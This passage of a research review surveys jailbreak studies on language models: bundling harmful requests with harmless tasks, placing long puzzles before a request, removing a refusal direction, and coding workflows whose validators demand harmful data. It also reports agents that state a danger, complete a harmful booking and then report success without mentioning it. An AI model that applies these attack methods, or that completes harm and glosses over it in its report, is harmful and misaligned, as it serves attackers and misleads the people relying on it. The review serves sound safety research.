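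Taking the highest score only helps if the filter can find the components and score them separately. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to do this without knowing where the harmful part is. The procedure deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a filter on each shortened version and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If a harmful request triggers the filter on its own and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, so the procedure is guaranteed to catch it. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of harmful prompts, and the procedure passed 97% of harmless ones.

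The guarantee is hard to extend to composite requests. An auxiliary task can be longer than 20 tokens, and the number of versions to check grows very quickly if the attacker can put padding in several places. A 200-token prompt with three blocks of padding, each up to 20 tokens long, has on the order of 64 billion versions to check. The original request must also appear intact in the prompt. If the attacker rewrites the request and the auxiliary tasks as a single question, no set of deletions will recover the original.

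Results from Google DeepMind suggest that rewriting is a serious problem for probes too. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each cyberattack request as part of a narrative. The probe with ten-token windows missed 42% of these prompts, compared with 9% of plain short requests. A filter that scores parts separately can miss harm that appears only when the parts are combined. Instead of relying on a filter, developers can train the model itself to refuse requests hidden in long lists.

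### Seven small models

Tian and Tandon tested composed queries on seven open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful targets from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and 50 auxiliary tasks from a collection of language exercises, such as translating a sentence or classifying its tone. For each target, they drew 20 bundles of each size from two to six tasks, favouring auxiliaries with low Llama Guard scores. Another model, Qwen3-32B, combined each bundle into one coherent query. Each tested model received the resulting 10,000 composed queries and the 100 direct requests. A separate classifier then judged whether each answer carried out the original target.

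The success rate is cumulative, so a target counts as reached if any query up to a given bundle size succeeded, including the direct request. Qwen3-4B carried out 3% of the direct requests. Including the 20 two-task queries for each target raised the rate to 86%, and including queries with up to six tasks raised it to 96%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same number of parameters but different later training, went from 0% to 35% and then to 73%. Mistral-7B started at 60% and reached 99%.

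Size made little difference among the original Qwen3 models, which ended at 99%, 96% and 97%, from smallest to largest. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 ended lower, which suggests that post-training matters more than size, at least for models this small.

The experiment doesn't test the dilution theory directly. Tian and Tandon sent every query to the models with no safety filter in between, so they measured the models' own refusals. They also calculated r(x) from the scores of the separate tasks and never had Llama Guard score the finished queries. We therefore don't know whether a classifier would rate a bundle with an average of 0.25 as any less harmful once it is a single question.

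Their theory does allow for this difference. In its fuller form, the attacker generates several wordings of each bundle and estimates two things for every wording: how harmful the whole query looks, and how clearly it still points to the target. The second measure is

ℓ_b(q) = log [ P(target is b, given query q) / P(target is b) ]

It is zero if reading the query makes the target no easier to identify, and it rises as the target becomes clearer. The attacker discards wordings that look too harmful or are too vague, and keeps the clearest of the rest. The experiment skipped this selection and used one wording per bundle.

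### Losing the target

An attacker who adds harmless tasks risks getting an answer that addresses those tasks but neglects the harmful request. Tian and Tandon used another language model to grade how fully each answer carried out the harmful request, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The averages below include refusals.

| Model | Direct request | Two tasks | Six tasks | Six tasks compared with direct |
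|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 83% |

For every model in the table, answers carried out less of the harmful request on average when the query also contained a harmless task. The drop was largest for Mistral-7B, which complied with most direct requests. By this measure, an attacker with only one attempt at Mistral-7B would have done better to ask directly. Harmless tasks after the first caused smaller drops, and Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed no consistent trend as more were added.

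Part of the decline may come from the models' 512-token output limit, which left less room for the target when an answer covered six tasks. As Tian and Tandon point out, the averages don't show that successful answers became less complete, because a higher share of refusals or off-topic answers would also lower them.

The percentages in the last column are only a rough guide because the grades behind them are somewhat doubtful. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0.098 on direct requests, even though the other classifier found no successes among them. The grading model must have given partial credit to answers that the classifier counted as failures.

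### More attempts and new wording

The jump from 3% to 86% on Qwen3-4B may not be due only to the added harmless task, because two other things changed. The two-task queries had 20 attempts, while the direct request had one. Qwen3-32B also reworded the target in every composed query but not in the direct request.

By rough arithmetic, 20 independent attempts would reach 86% of targets if each had about a 9% chance of success, or a higher average chance if some targets are easier than others. That is still more than the 3% for direct requests, so a single composed query probably did work better than a single direct one. But the improvement could be as small as threefold, rather than the nearly thirtyfold suggested by the reported rates. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chance of about 2% per attempt would be enough to reach 35% of targets, and a method with that chance could plausibly fail on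 all 100 direct requests.

The apparent benefit of larger bundles has the same problem, because each increase in size came with another 20 attempts. If every target were equally easy and six-task queries worked no better than two-task ones, five rounds of 20 attempts would raise the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 35% to 88%. The actual rate was 73%, so the results aren't evidence that larger bundles are more effective.

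There is better evidence that wording matters. When Tian and Tandon had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, write queries for the same 10,000 bundles, success on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fell from 73% to 57% with the same number of attempts.

Rewording and retrying can produce an equally large jump without auxiliary tasks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, also used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They had a model rephrase each one as a question about how people did such things in the past, and made 20 attempts. Success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% according to one judge and to 65% according to another. According to the first judge, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, so most of the increase came from the rewording. But the past tense itself disguises the request, and ordinary paraphrases might succeed much less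 often.

Repeating a harmful request unchanged can also produce successes. Nguyen and colleagues resampled Llama 2's answers to unchanged requests, and half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100, according to their stricter judge. They recommend giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that a new jailbreak tested with many attempts should have to beat plain resampling.

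Repeating the direct request would not have worked in Tian and Tandon's experiment, because they had turned off the randomness in the tested models' answers. The experiment lacks a control in which Qwen3-32B rewords each target 20 times without adding a task. Comparing those results with the results of the 20 two-task queries would show what the auxiliary task contributes. A second control could keep the target's original wording and put it in a plain list with the auxiliary tasks, which would show whether adding tasks has any effect without rewording. A comparison of bundle sizes should give each size the same number of attempts and not carry over successes from smaller bundles.

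Someone would also need to check that the reworded queries are still requests for the same thing. In the plagiarism example, the direct request is about bypassing detection software. In the composed version, the user wants to keep a research paper original and avoid being flagged when rephrasing existing ideas. The answer was counted as a jailbreak, but the excerpt from it is general advice on paraphrasing that an assistant could reasonably give a student.

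## Long puzzles placed before a harmful request

An attacker can also make the model work through a long, harmless task before it reaches the harmful request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a sudoku, logic grid or similar puzzle before each request, and four commercial models complied almost every time. The result was surprising because OpenAI had reported nine months earlier that longer reasoning tends to make models harder to attack.

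### Why researchers expected longer reasoning to help

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a chat model without a chain of thought has to refuse or comply from the first words of its answer. A reasoning model can decide before, during or at the end of its reasoning, so it has more opportunities to detect that a request is harmful.

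*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with increasing amounts of reasoning and no training against any of the attacks. On tasks with one clearly correct answer, such as a sum accompanied by a planted instruction to answer 42, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Forty human testers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five reasoning settings. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

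The same study found exceptions. Extra reasoning made little difference when another model reworded the harmful requests, which the researchers attributed to rewordings that no longer clearly broke the rules. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues called this "nerd sniping" and warned that an attacker might get a model to spend its reasoning on something unrelated to the safety policy, and a long puzzle is an obvious way to do that.

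### The pilot and the main test

In a pilot without puzzles, Zhao and colleagues gave harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model, and varied how much it reasoned. It complied with 27% of requests when they replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when they prompted it to work through the problem step by step. But the conditions differ in more than length. The first removes the reasoning, and the third adds an instruction that presents the harmful request as a problem to solve, which could encourage compliance by itself.

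In the main test, each prompt consisted of a benign puzzle, the harmful request and a short cue to give the final answer. The researchers used the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and compared their attack with three earlier ones aimed at reasoning models.

| Model | Puzzle attack | AutoRAN | H-CoT | Mousetrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 61% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% | 60% | 44% |
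| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 47% | 65% | 25% |

The lead over the other attacks is large, especially on Claude 4 Sonnet. But an automated process revised the prompts in response to the target's refusals, so these results reflect a persistent attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four targets, also served as the judge. The comparison includes neither the harmful requests on their own nor the same prompts with a shorter puzzle, so it can't show how much the puzzle's length contributed.

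### The refusal direction

To explain why the attack works, Zhao and colleagues looked for a refusal signal inside an open model. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record this vector for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1 and call it the refusal direction, r. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each kind to compute one (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, 2026).

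For any vector h, the refusal component measures how far h points in that direction:

R = h · r

Researchers can then remove the direction from h, or add more of it:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

h′ = h + α r

Here α sets the strength of the addition. If vectors had only two numbers, with r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the refusal component would be 3. Removing the direction would leave (0, 4), and adding it with α = 2 would give (5, 4).

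Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this one direction disables refusal in ordinary chat models. Zhao's team found much the same in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers, using a direction taken from layer 25. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it during harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%, as measured by a search for refusal phrases.

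The results are less clear-cut in other reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusal directions from four of them and got more harmful answers from each, but the method worked less reliably than in chat models. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tests. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

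Refusal can have more than one internal form even when a single control is effective. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including replies to requests that were too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals in several other categories.

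### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues propose that long, harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal, an effect they call refusal dilution. A language model's attention heads gather information from earlier tokens and give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. According to this account, tokens from the harmful request strengthen the refusal signal and tokens about the puzzle weaken it. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 100-token request would get about 9% of the weight alongside 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.2% alongside 47,000. A filter that averages scores over a prompt has a similar weakness, but this dilution would happen inside the model that has to refuse.

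Real attention heads don't weight tokens equally, so the researchers tested the effect in Qwen3-14B. They took a 47,000-token chain of thought about a puzzle and cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens. When the prompt included a harmful request, the refusal component in the later layers was lower after longer reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a weaker trend in the same direction between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

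The researchers took this measurement at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model began to analyse the harmful request. A model working on a sudoku has little reason to be close to refusing. It would be more damaging if the signal stayed weak once the model turned to the request, but this measurement doesn't cover that stage.

Their attention measurement divides the total attention on the harmful request by the total attention on the puzzle. Both parts of the prompt stay the same as the chain of thought grows, so extra reasoning tokens can't lower the ratio just by taking attention from both equally. The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, the longest they could test with the memory they had. This drop of about 17% supports the idea of dilution but seems small for an attack that makes models comply almost every time.

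They then tested whether the affected heads matter for refusal. From layers 15 to 35, they picked the 60 heads whose attention ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew. With all 60 switched off, the refusal component no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In a smaller test, switching off six of the selected heads weakened the refusal component more than switching off six random ones. Six selected heads from layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than six from layers 23 to 35.

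The random control makes it unlikely that just any damage to the model would have had the same effect. But these tests measured the internal signal, not how often the model refused. The earlier experiment did show that removing the signal made Qwen3-14B comply. It is still uncertain whether a puzzle lowers the signal enough to cause the failures in the main test, particularly in commercial models whose internal activity the researchers couldn't examine.

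### Length or disguise

The puzzle also changes how the request looks. In an attack on GPT-5 that Zhao and colleagues publish, the original request is for ways to stop a child labourer from talking to the police. The prompt rewrites this in neutral business language as an exercise about a workplace puzzle. GPT-5's answer describes a supervisor who keeps an apprentice from revealing trade secrets to an inspector, and it mentions neither child labour nor the police. A model could write that answer without having missed or overridden anything, and it is debatable whether the answer fulfils the original request at all.

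A test on GPT-5-mini is also evidence against reasoning length as the main cause. The attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The largest gap is four requests, which could easily be chance. If long reasoning made the model stop refusing, the attack should have succeeded much less often at minimal effort. Zhao's team caution that they don't know how directly the effort setting controls the length of the chain of thought.

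*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) controlled how long 12 open reasoning models reasoned. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a set budget and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. As the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, refusal rates for plain harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B stayed at around 70%. Refusals fell by 20% to 40% only when the researchers judged the chain of thought instead of the final answer, because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear.

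This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that longer reasoning weakens refusals. The s1-32B pilot results may partly reflect whether the model reasoned at all. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three small DeepSeek-R1 models refused much more reliably with the chain of thought switched off.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) best separates the effect of length from the effect of disguise. The researchers gave 15 models the same 100 harmful requests in two forms, stated outright or split into fragments that the model had to put together. They buried both forms in up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books. An answer counted as safe unless the judge gave it the top score for carrying out the request.

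With no added text, 100% of answers to the stated requests were safe, compared with 55% for the fragmented ones. With 64,000 tokens added, the figures were 95% and 42%. Fragmenting the request therefore reduced safety far more than adding text did, although added text made answers to fragmented requests somewhat less safe. These figures are averages, and some models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% even on stated requests, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The models read the added text rather than writing it as reasoning, so the study tests only part of the dilution account.

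In the same study, more reasoning made answers safer. On fragmented requests with 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Chains of thought from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggest that more reasoning helps the model recognise that the assembled request is harmful. At low effort, 73% of its answers were unsafe because it had assembled the request without recognising the harm, compared with 13% at high effort.

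The subject of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. Fu and colleagues' models could reason only about what the fragments meant, whereas a sudoku uses up reasoning without revealing anything about the request. An experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggests that content matters. They supplied the first sentence of a small DeepSeek model's chain of thought about a request for help with identity theft, and let the model write the rest 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.00 out of 1 when the sentence said that someone was asking for this help, and 0.98 when it presented the crime as something the model was trying to figure out. A prompt that opens with a puzzle might well lead a model to begin its reasoning in the second way.

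Adding two conditions to Zhao's main test would help settle the question. One would use the reworded request without the puzzle, and the other would put a plainly worded request after an unrelated puzzle of the same length.

### Defences and newer models

If reasoning can lead a model away from refusing, one remedy is to train it to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model, such as the original model with its reasoning switched off. They then trained the reasoning model in two ways, using the classifier's judgements to adjust its internal representation of the prompt and giving it examples in which it refused harmful requests before any chain of thought. On six open models, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts automatically, fell from between 44% and 69% to at most 4%.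 The models scored about as well as before on mathematics and science tests.

Those tests didn't include the puzzle attack. An early decision should be unaffected by the reasoning that follows, but it has to rely on the prompt as written. It would probably work less well when the harm becomes clear only after the model has solved the puzzle or pieced together the request.

Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model on their fragmented requests. The share of safe answers rose from 34% to 82% with one method and 55% with the other, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from under 2% to 41% and 36%, respectively. Extra reasoning is another option, though it may do little for weak models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it adds more robustness when the model is already robust and when the attack's components resemble the training data.

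Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the refusal signal throughout the model's reasoning, or forcing the model to keep attending to harmful parts of the prompt. They informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing, and several were evaluating countermeasures.

The success rates of 94% to 100% come from models that are now well over a year old, so they are a poor guide to the best-defended current ones. Franco's adaptive attacks in 2026 succeeded less than 9% of the time on Anthropic's newer models, although they relied on rewriting requests rather than on long puzzles. An informal report, *the model flagged its own manipulation in its thinking trace*, describes how the consumer preview of Gemini 3 Pro, from Google's next generation of models, gave instructions for attacking a university's web portal after several turns of complex puzzles in late 2025. The enterprise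 version did not have the problem, so the difference may lie in the safeguards around the model.

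## Programs that cannot finish without harmful data

In the attacks described so far, the user asks for harmful content, even if a disguise or a long puzzle makes the request hard to spot. *Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which nobody openly asks for it. A user tells an assistant to get an ordinary program working, but the program won't run until someone fills in text that the assistant would normally refuse to write. The assistant usually writes it. Wu and colleagues say a model shows "internal safety collapse" when it produces harmful content during an otherwise ordinary task, without an openly malicious instruction.

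### A task, a validator and missing data

Suppose a program prints name badges from a guest list and stops with an error because three names are missing. An assistant told to finish the job reads the error message, makes up three names and runs the program again. It worked out from the program and the error that it should invent names, though nobody told it to.

Wu and colleagues describe this structure as Task, Validator, Data. The task is the program's job, here printing badges. The validator is the code that checks the list and rejects it while names are missing. The data are what the assistant has to supply.

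Suppose the program tests a toxicity classifier, a model that flags abusive text. A meaningful test needs both acceptable and toxic messages, and the toxic ones are missing. The assistant can follow the same steps as before, but this time it has to write abuse that it would probably refuse to produce on request. As it stands, the task is inseparable because the test can't pass without the toxic text.

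A validator gives a model working on a task a signal of success, much like the automatic checks used in training, so an attacker who controls the validator can make harmful text a condition of success. This is a form of reward hijacking, in which an attacker controls the signal that a trainer or an agent treats as success. The attacker could be the user or someone whose program an honest user has copied. The second case resembles a prompt injection, except that the program needn't contain planted instructions.

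The model does exactly the work that the check requires, so the result isn't reward hacking. In one run that Wu and colleagues publish, GPT-5.2 first wrote an unsafe example full of disclaimers and counterarguments. The classifier labelled it safe, so the test failed. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to its hedging, removed the hedges and passed the test with a more harmful example than its first.

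### Results on four models

The benchmark, ISC-Bench, contains 53 workflows built around real software in eight fields, including 16 in computational biology and 10 in computational chemistry. Wu and colleagues measured how harmful the output was on only three workflows, all from AI safety and machine learning. One tests the safety classifier Llama Guard, one tests a toxicity classifier, and one builds a detector for text that differs from the rest of a collection. The missing text in each run had to concern one of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-4o scored the model's text from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the text completely fulfilled the harmful request, counted as a failure.

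In single-prompt mode, the model received the program, the incomplete data and the error message as text, and wrote one reply. In agent mode, it could open the files, edit the data and run the program, but it couldn't change the validator. The table compares both modes with CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that scrambles a harmful request with a simple encryption scheme. CodeChameleon did best on average among 14 existing jailbreaks.

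| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, single prompt | 88% | 88% | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| Workflow, agent | 92% | 89% | 77% | 74% | 83% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 69% | 71% | 52% | 51% |

The first version of the paper reported 95.3%, which is higher because it averaged each model's worst result across tasks and modes.

The models' ranking reverses between the two modes. Grok 4.1 failed most often with a single prompt and least often as an agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from joint lowest to highest. A lower rate in agent mode may not mean better judgement, because an agent that fails to produce the data also counts as safe. But the mode clearly affected Claude's behaviour. When Wu and colleagues added a reminder to check for harmful requests, its failure rate fell to 23% with a single prompt but stayed at 92% in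 agent mode. Agents also put the harmful text in a file, so a grader that sees only the final reply could miss it.

The models rarely completed just the legitimate part of the task. Wu and colleagues classified 600 runs from each of five models, and most ended in detailed harmful content, a full refusal, or an explanation of how to finish the task that supplied no data. Detailed harmful content was the most common result, and full refusals were rare. The validator gives no credit for a partial answer. Some models tried harmless substitutes, but when the validator rejected these, the models usually moved on to one of the other outcomes.

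Newer models write harmful data more often on these tasks partly because they are better at programming. With no worked example, Qwen 2.5-14B wrote harmful data 22% of the time, compared with 80% for the newer Qwen 3-14B. One completed example raised Qwen 2.5-14B's rate to 96%, so its lower rate without one evidently didn't reflect a firm refusal. Some of the increase may be imitation, though, because the example also showed the model what harmful data looked like. In *HarmProfile*, a collection of more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, more capable models produced outputs that were both more harmful and more varied. *HarmProfile* shares several authors with the study of internal safety collapse.

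### Genuine, fabricated and unrelated tasks

In their most informative experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how well the harmful data fit the task. The genuine version tests Llama Guard, which nobody can evaluate properly without unsafe examples. The fabricated version involves no real tool. The unrelated version uses a model that finds answers to questions in a passage of text, a task that doesn't require harmful responses.

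| Task | GPT-5.2 failures | DeepSeek-V3.2 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 97% | 98% |
| Fabricated | 43% | 94% |
| Unrelated | 23% | 73% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with the main results, because a score of 4 also counted as a failure. The fabricated task also differed between the two models. GPT-5.2's relied on a nonexistent software library, and DeepSeek-V3.2's involved a table in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The gap between 43% and 94% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models. The 50-point gap on the unrelated task is better evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 is less sensitive to context.

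Wu and colleagues conclude that when harmful data are a natural part of a legitimate program, writing them becomes part of the model's normal problem-solving. This is an example of task pressure, a model's tendency to finish a task it has started. A general tendency to finish can't explain the table by itself, because GPT-5.2 had a task to finish in all three versions and its failure rate still fell by 74 points. The tendency would have to be stronger when harmful text looks like the natural way to complete the task.

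Another explanation is that GPT-5.2 treated the genuine task as a good reason to help. People who build safety classifiers do need unsafe examples, and a model that considers the likely purpose of a request might decide to provide them. A program that uses the same text to test reading comprehension looks much more suspicious. If so, GPT-5.2 was applying its safety training and judging the request acceptable, rather than overriding that training under pressure. GPT-5.2 may also have been less able to complete a task built on a library it had never seen, which would lower its rate of safety failures even if it were just as willing to help.

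A further test suggests that a plausible purpose isn't enough to make the model comply. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in which a workflow had produced harmful text and asked directly for a dataset for the same task and software, without the program files or the error message. The model refused 74 of these requests. The files and error message must have contributed to the model's compliance in the workflow, perhaps by creating pressure to fix the program or by making the stated purpose more believable.

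More reasoning lowered the model's failure rate only from 97% to 89%. The model reasoned mostly about how to finish the task and seldom about whether the content was appropriate. As in the puzzle attacks, extra reasoning seems to help less when it isn't about the harm.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) treats a wider range of cases as goal-harm conflicts, in which a model must either do something harmful or give up its goal. The researchers measured models' preferences from the scores the models gave to possible answers, and found that the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm had additive effects. If these effects add on a log-odds scale, an increase in importance that raises the chance of a harmful choice from 50% to 88% would raise a 1% chance only to about 7%. Task pressure would then have its largest effect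 on borderline requests. ISC-Bench offers little support for that prediction, because failure rates were high in all ten JailbreakBench categories, though the categories aren't ranked by severity.

### Permission to leave the task unfinished

If models write harmful data because they are trying to finish the task, telling them to leave it unfinished should help. Pan, Wu and Yao (2026), in *SafeRedirect*, tested such a system prompt on seven models, using the same three workflows in single-prompt mode. The prompt describes coding and testing tasks that call for harmful content, and tells the model to let them fail, give a fixed refusal and leave the gaps in the data unfilled.

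The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.2% to 8.0%. The general safety reminder that Wu and colleagues had tried reduced it only to 55.0%. Without any defence, the rates were lower than in the original study. GPT-5.2, for example, gave unsafe answers 58.7% of the time, compared with 88%. Pan and colleagues used Grok 4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference.

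They also changed one part of the prompt at a time on three models. The table shows the two changes that weakened the prompt on all three.

| System prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Full version | 4.0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Without the instruction to let the task fail | 49.3% | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| With only a general description of when it applies | 90.3% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

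Removing the instruction to let the task fail made all three models less safe, as the task-pressure account predicts. But the prompt version with a general description kept that instruction and had almost no effect on Grok. That version applied to any task that "requires generating harmful content", and Grok apparently didn't count a classifier test as such a task until the prompt mentioned testing. This fits the idea that the model considered the test data acceptable. The full prompt may work partly by stating that such data isn't acceptable.

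The prompt also makes no exception for honest users, so a developer with a good reason to test a classifier on toxic text would get the same refusal as an attacker.

### Noting the harm and going on

Wu and colleagues also conclude that agents can recognise the harm and proceed anyway. The clearest case they publish comes from MiMo-7B-RL, a small open model. Its written reasoning identifies a request for a body-shaming campaign as harmful, then concludes that the safe example should be a refusal and the unsafe example should provide the campaign.

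This is weak evidence of a model overriding its own objections. The task called for one safe and one unsafe example, so MiMo had to recognise the harm to label them correctly. In the published reasoning, MiMo never treats the harm as a reason to stop.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a different kind of task. It tests agents that operate a computer by reading screens and clicking. In one scenario, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the session as a 40 °C hot tub, and another notes that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming alone, but together they show that the booking could hurt her.

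The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each with a harmless counterpart. In the hot tub example, the counterpart lowers the water temperature to 32 °C. The researchers read the outcome from the booking site's logs, so they didn't need a model to judge it. Apart from two specialised computer-use models, the openly available and lower-cost commercial agents completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. They completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the harmless counterparts, so they were capable of doing the work.

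These agents caused harm less often with reasoning switched on, but many still went ahead after stating the problem. One DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before confirming in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs. The other reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues checked did so in 50% to 69% of theirs. The agents then reported success without mentioning the danger.

Task pressure may not fully explain this behaviour. When one sentence in the user's instruction stated the danger, harmful bookings fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%, even though the task was the same and the pressure to finish it should have been about as strong. The same warning on a screen was much less effective. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, and the agents respected those even less often. The agents seem to be generally poor at acting on facts they come across while working,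 whether or not the facts concern safety.

The newest commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol, completed the harmful booking far less often, in at most 3.6% of runs. But in three of the five configurations tested, they also completed just 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless bookings. Only GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort was both safe and useful, completing 3.6% of harmful bookings and 83.6% of harmless ones.

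### How far the benchmark results apply

Wu and colleagues kept a workflow in ISC-Bench only if at least one of five test models produced the harmful content within five attempts and also refused the same request when the researchers made it directly. Between attempts, their software could revise the prompt or the files. The benchmark therefore shows that such tasks exist in many fields but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how often models encounter them in ordinary work.

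The same caution applies to their finding that every model they evaluated failed in at least one configuration. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each workflow would have about a 93% chance of failing at least one of the 53. Their public collection now includes cases from 62 models, including Claude Fable 5, but no failure rates for them. The four models with measured rates are no longer close to the best available.

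Some of the recorded failures may also not be failures. Developers need toxic text to build toxicity classifiers, and the text the models wrote was useful for that. Wu and colleagues trained Toxic-BERT, the classifier from one of the scored workflows, on 3,811 of the generated records and tested it on HateCheck, a public set of examples for hate-speech detectors. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.450 to 0.829 on one measure.

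The problem is greater in the 50 workflows without severity scores. Under the judge's instructions for one biology workflow, an answer is unsafe if it names regulated pathogens or gives their reference numbers in GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences. A student could find either in minutes. Wu and colleagues accept that measuring harm across the full benchmark would require experts in each field.

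A legitimate purpose doesn't make the output harmless. A convincing phishing email is just as useful to a fraudster if it comes from a classifier's test file. The test also may not need an email that would work. A model could write a recognisable but useless example, or suggest an existing collection such as HateCheck. Wu and colleagues recommend more work on safe substitutes, though the validators in their tests usually rejected these.

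### Harmful text that the user supplies

Chu and colleagues study requests to perform ordinary tasks on harmful text that already exists. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks that would be harmless with other material, including translation, summarising, polishing and story writing. They gave all 12,213 combinations to nine models.

Translation led to harmful output most often, in 51.2% of cases on average, followed by summarising at 40.0%. Rates were lowest when the model had to write mostly from its own knowledge, at 7.1% for new posts on the same topic as the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average across the nine tasks, at 44.8%, and Llama 3 the lowest, at 4.3%. Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

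Calling a translation harmful is questionable, because the user already has the text. Chu and colleagues compare the model to a professional translator, whose code of ethics may require refusing material about making weapons. By contrast, OpenAI's published rules, as summarized by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, allow a model to transform restricted content, including hazardous information, when the user provides it. Under that rule, a model that translates a user's document about weapons is following its developer's policy. A translation can still do harm by reaching new readers, as with the blackmail letter to the man in Lyon, but it gives the user less than a workflow in which the model has to write the dangerous part.

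The labels also came from OpenAI's moderation model, which detects harmful content but doesn't measure what an answer adds. On 600 human-labelled responses, it performed about as well as two classifiers with roughly 80% accuracy.

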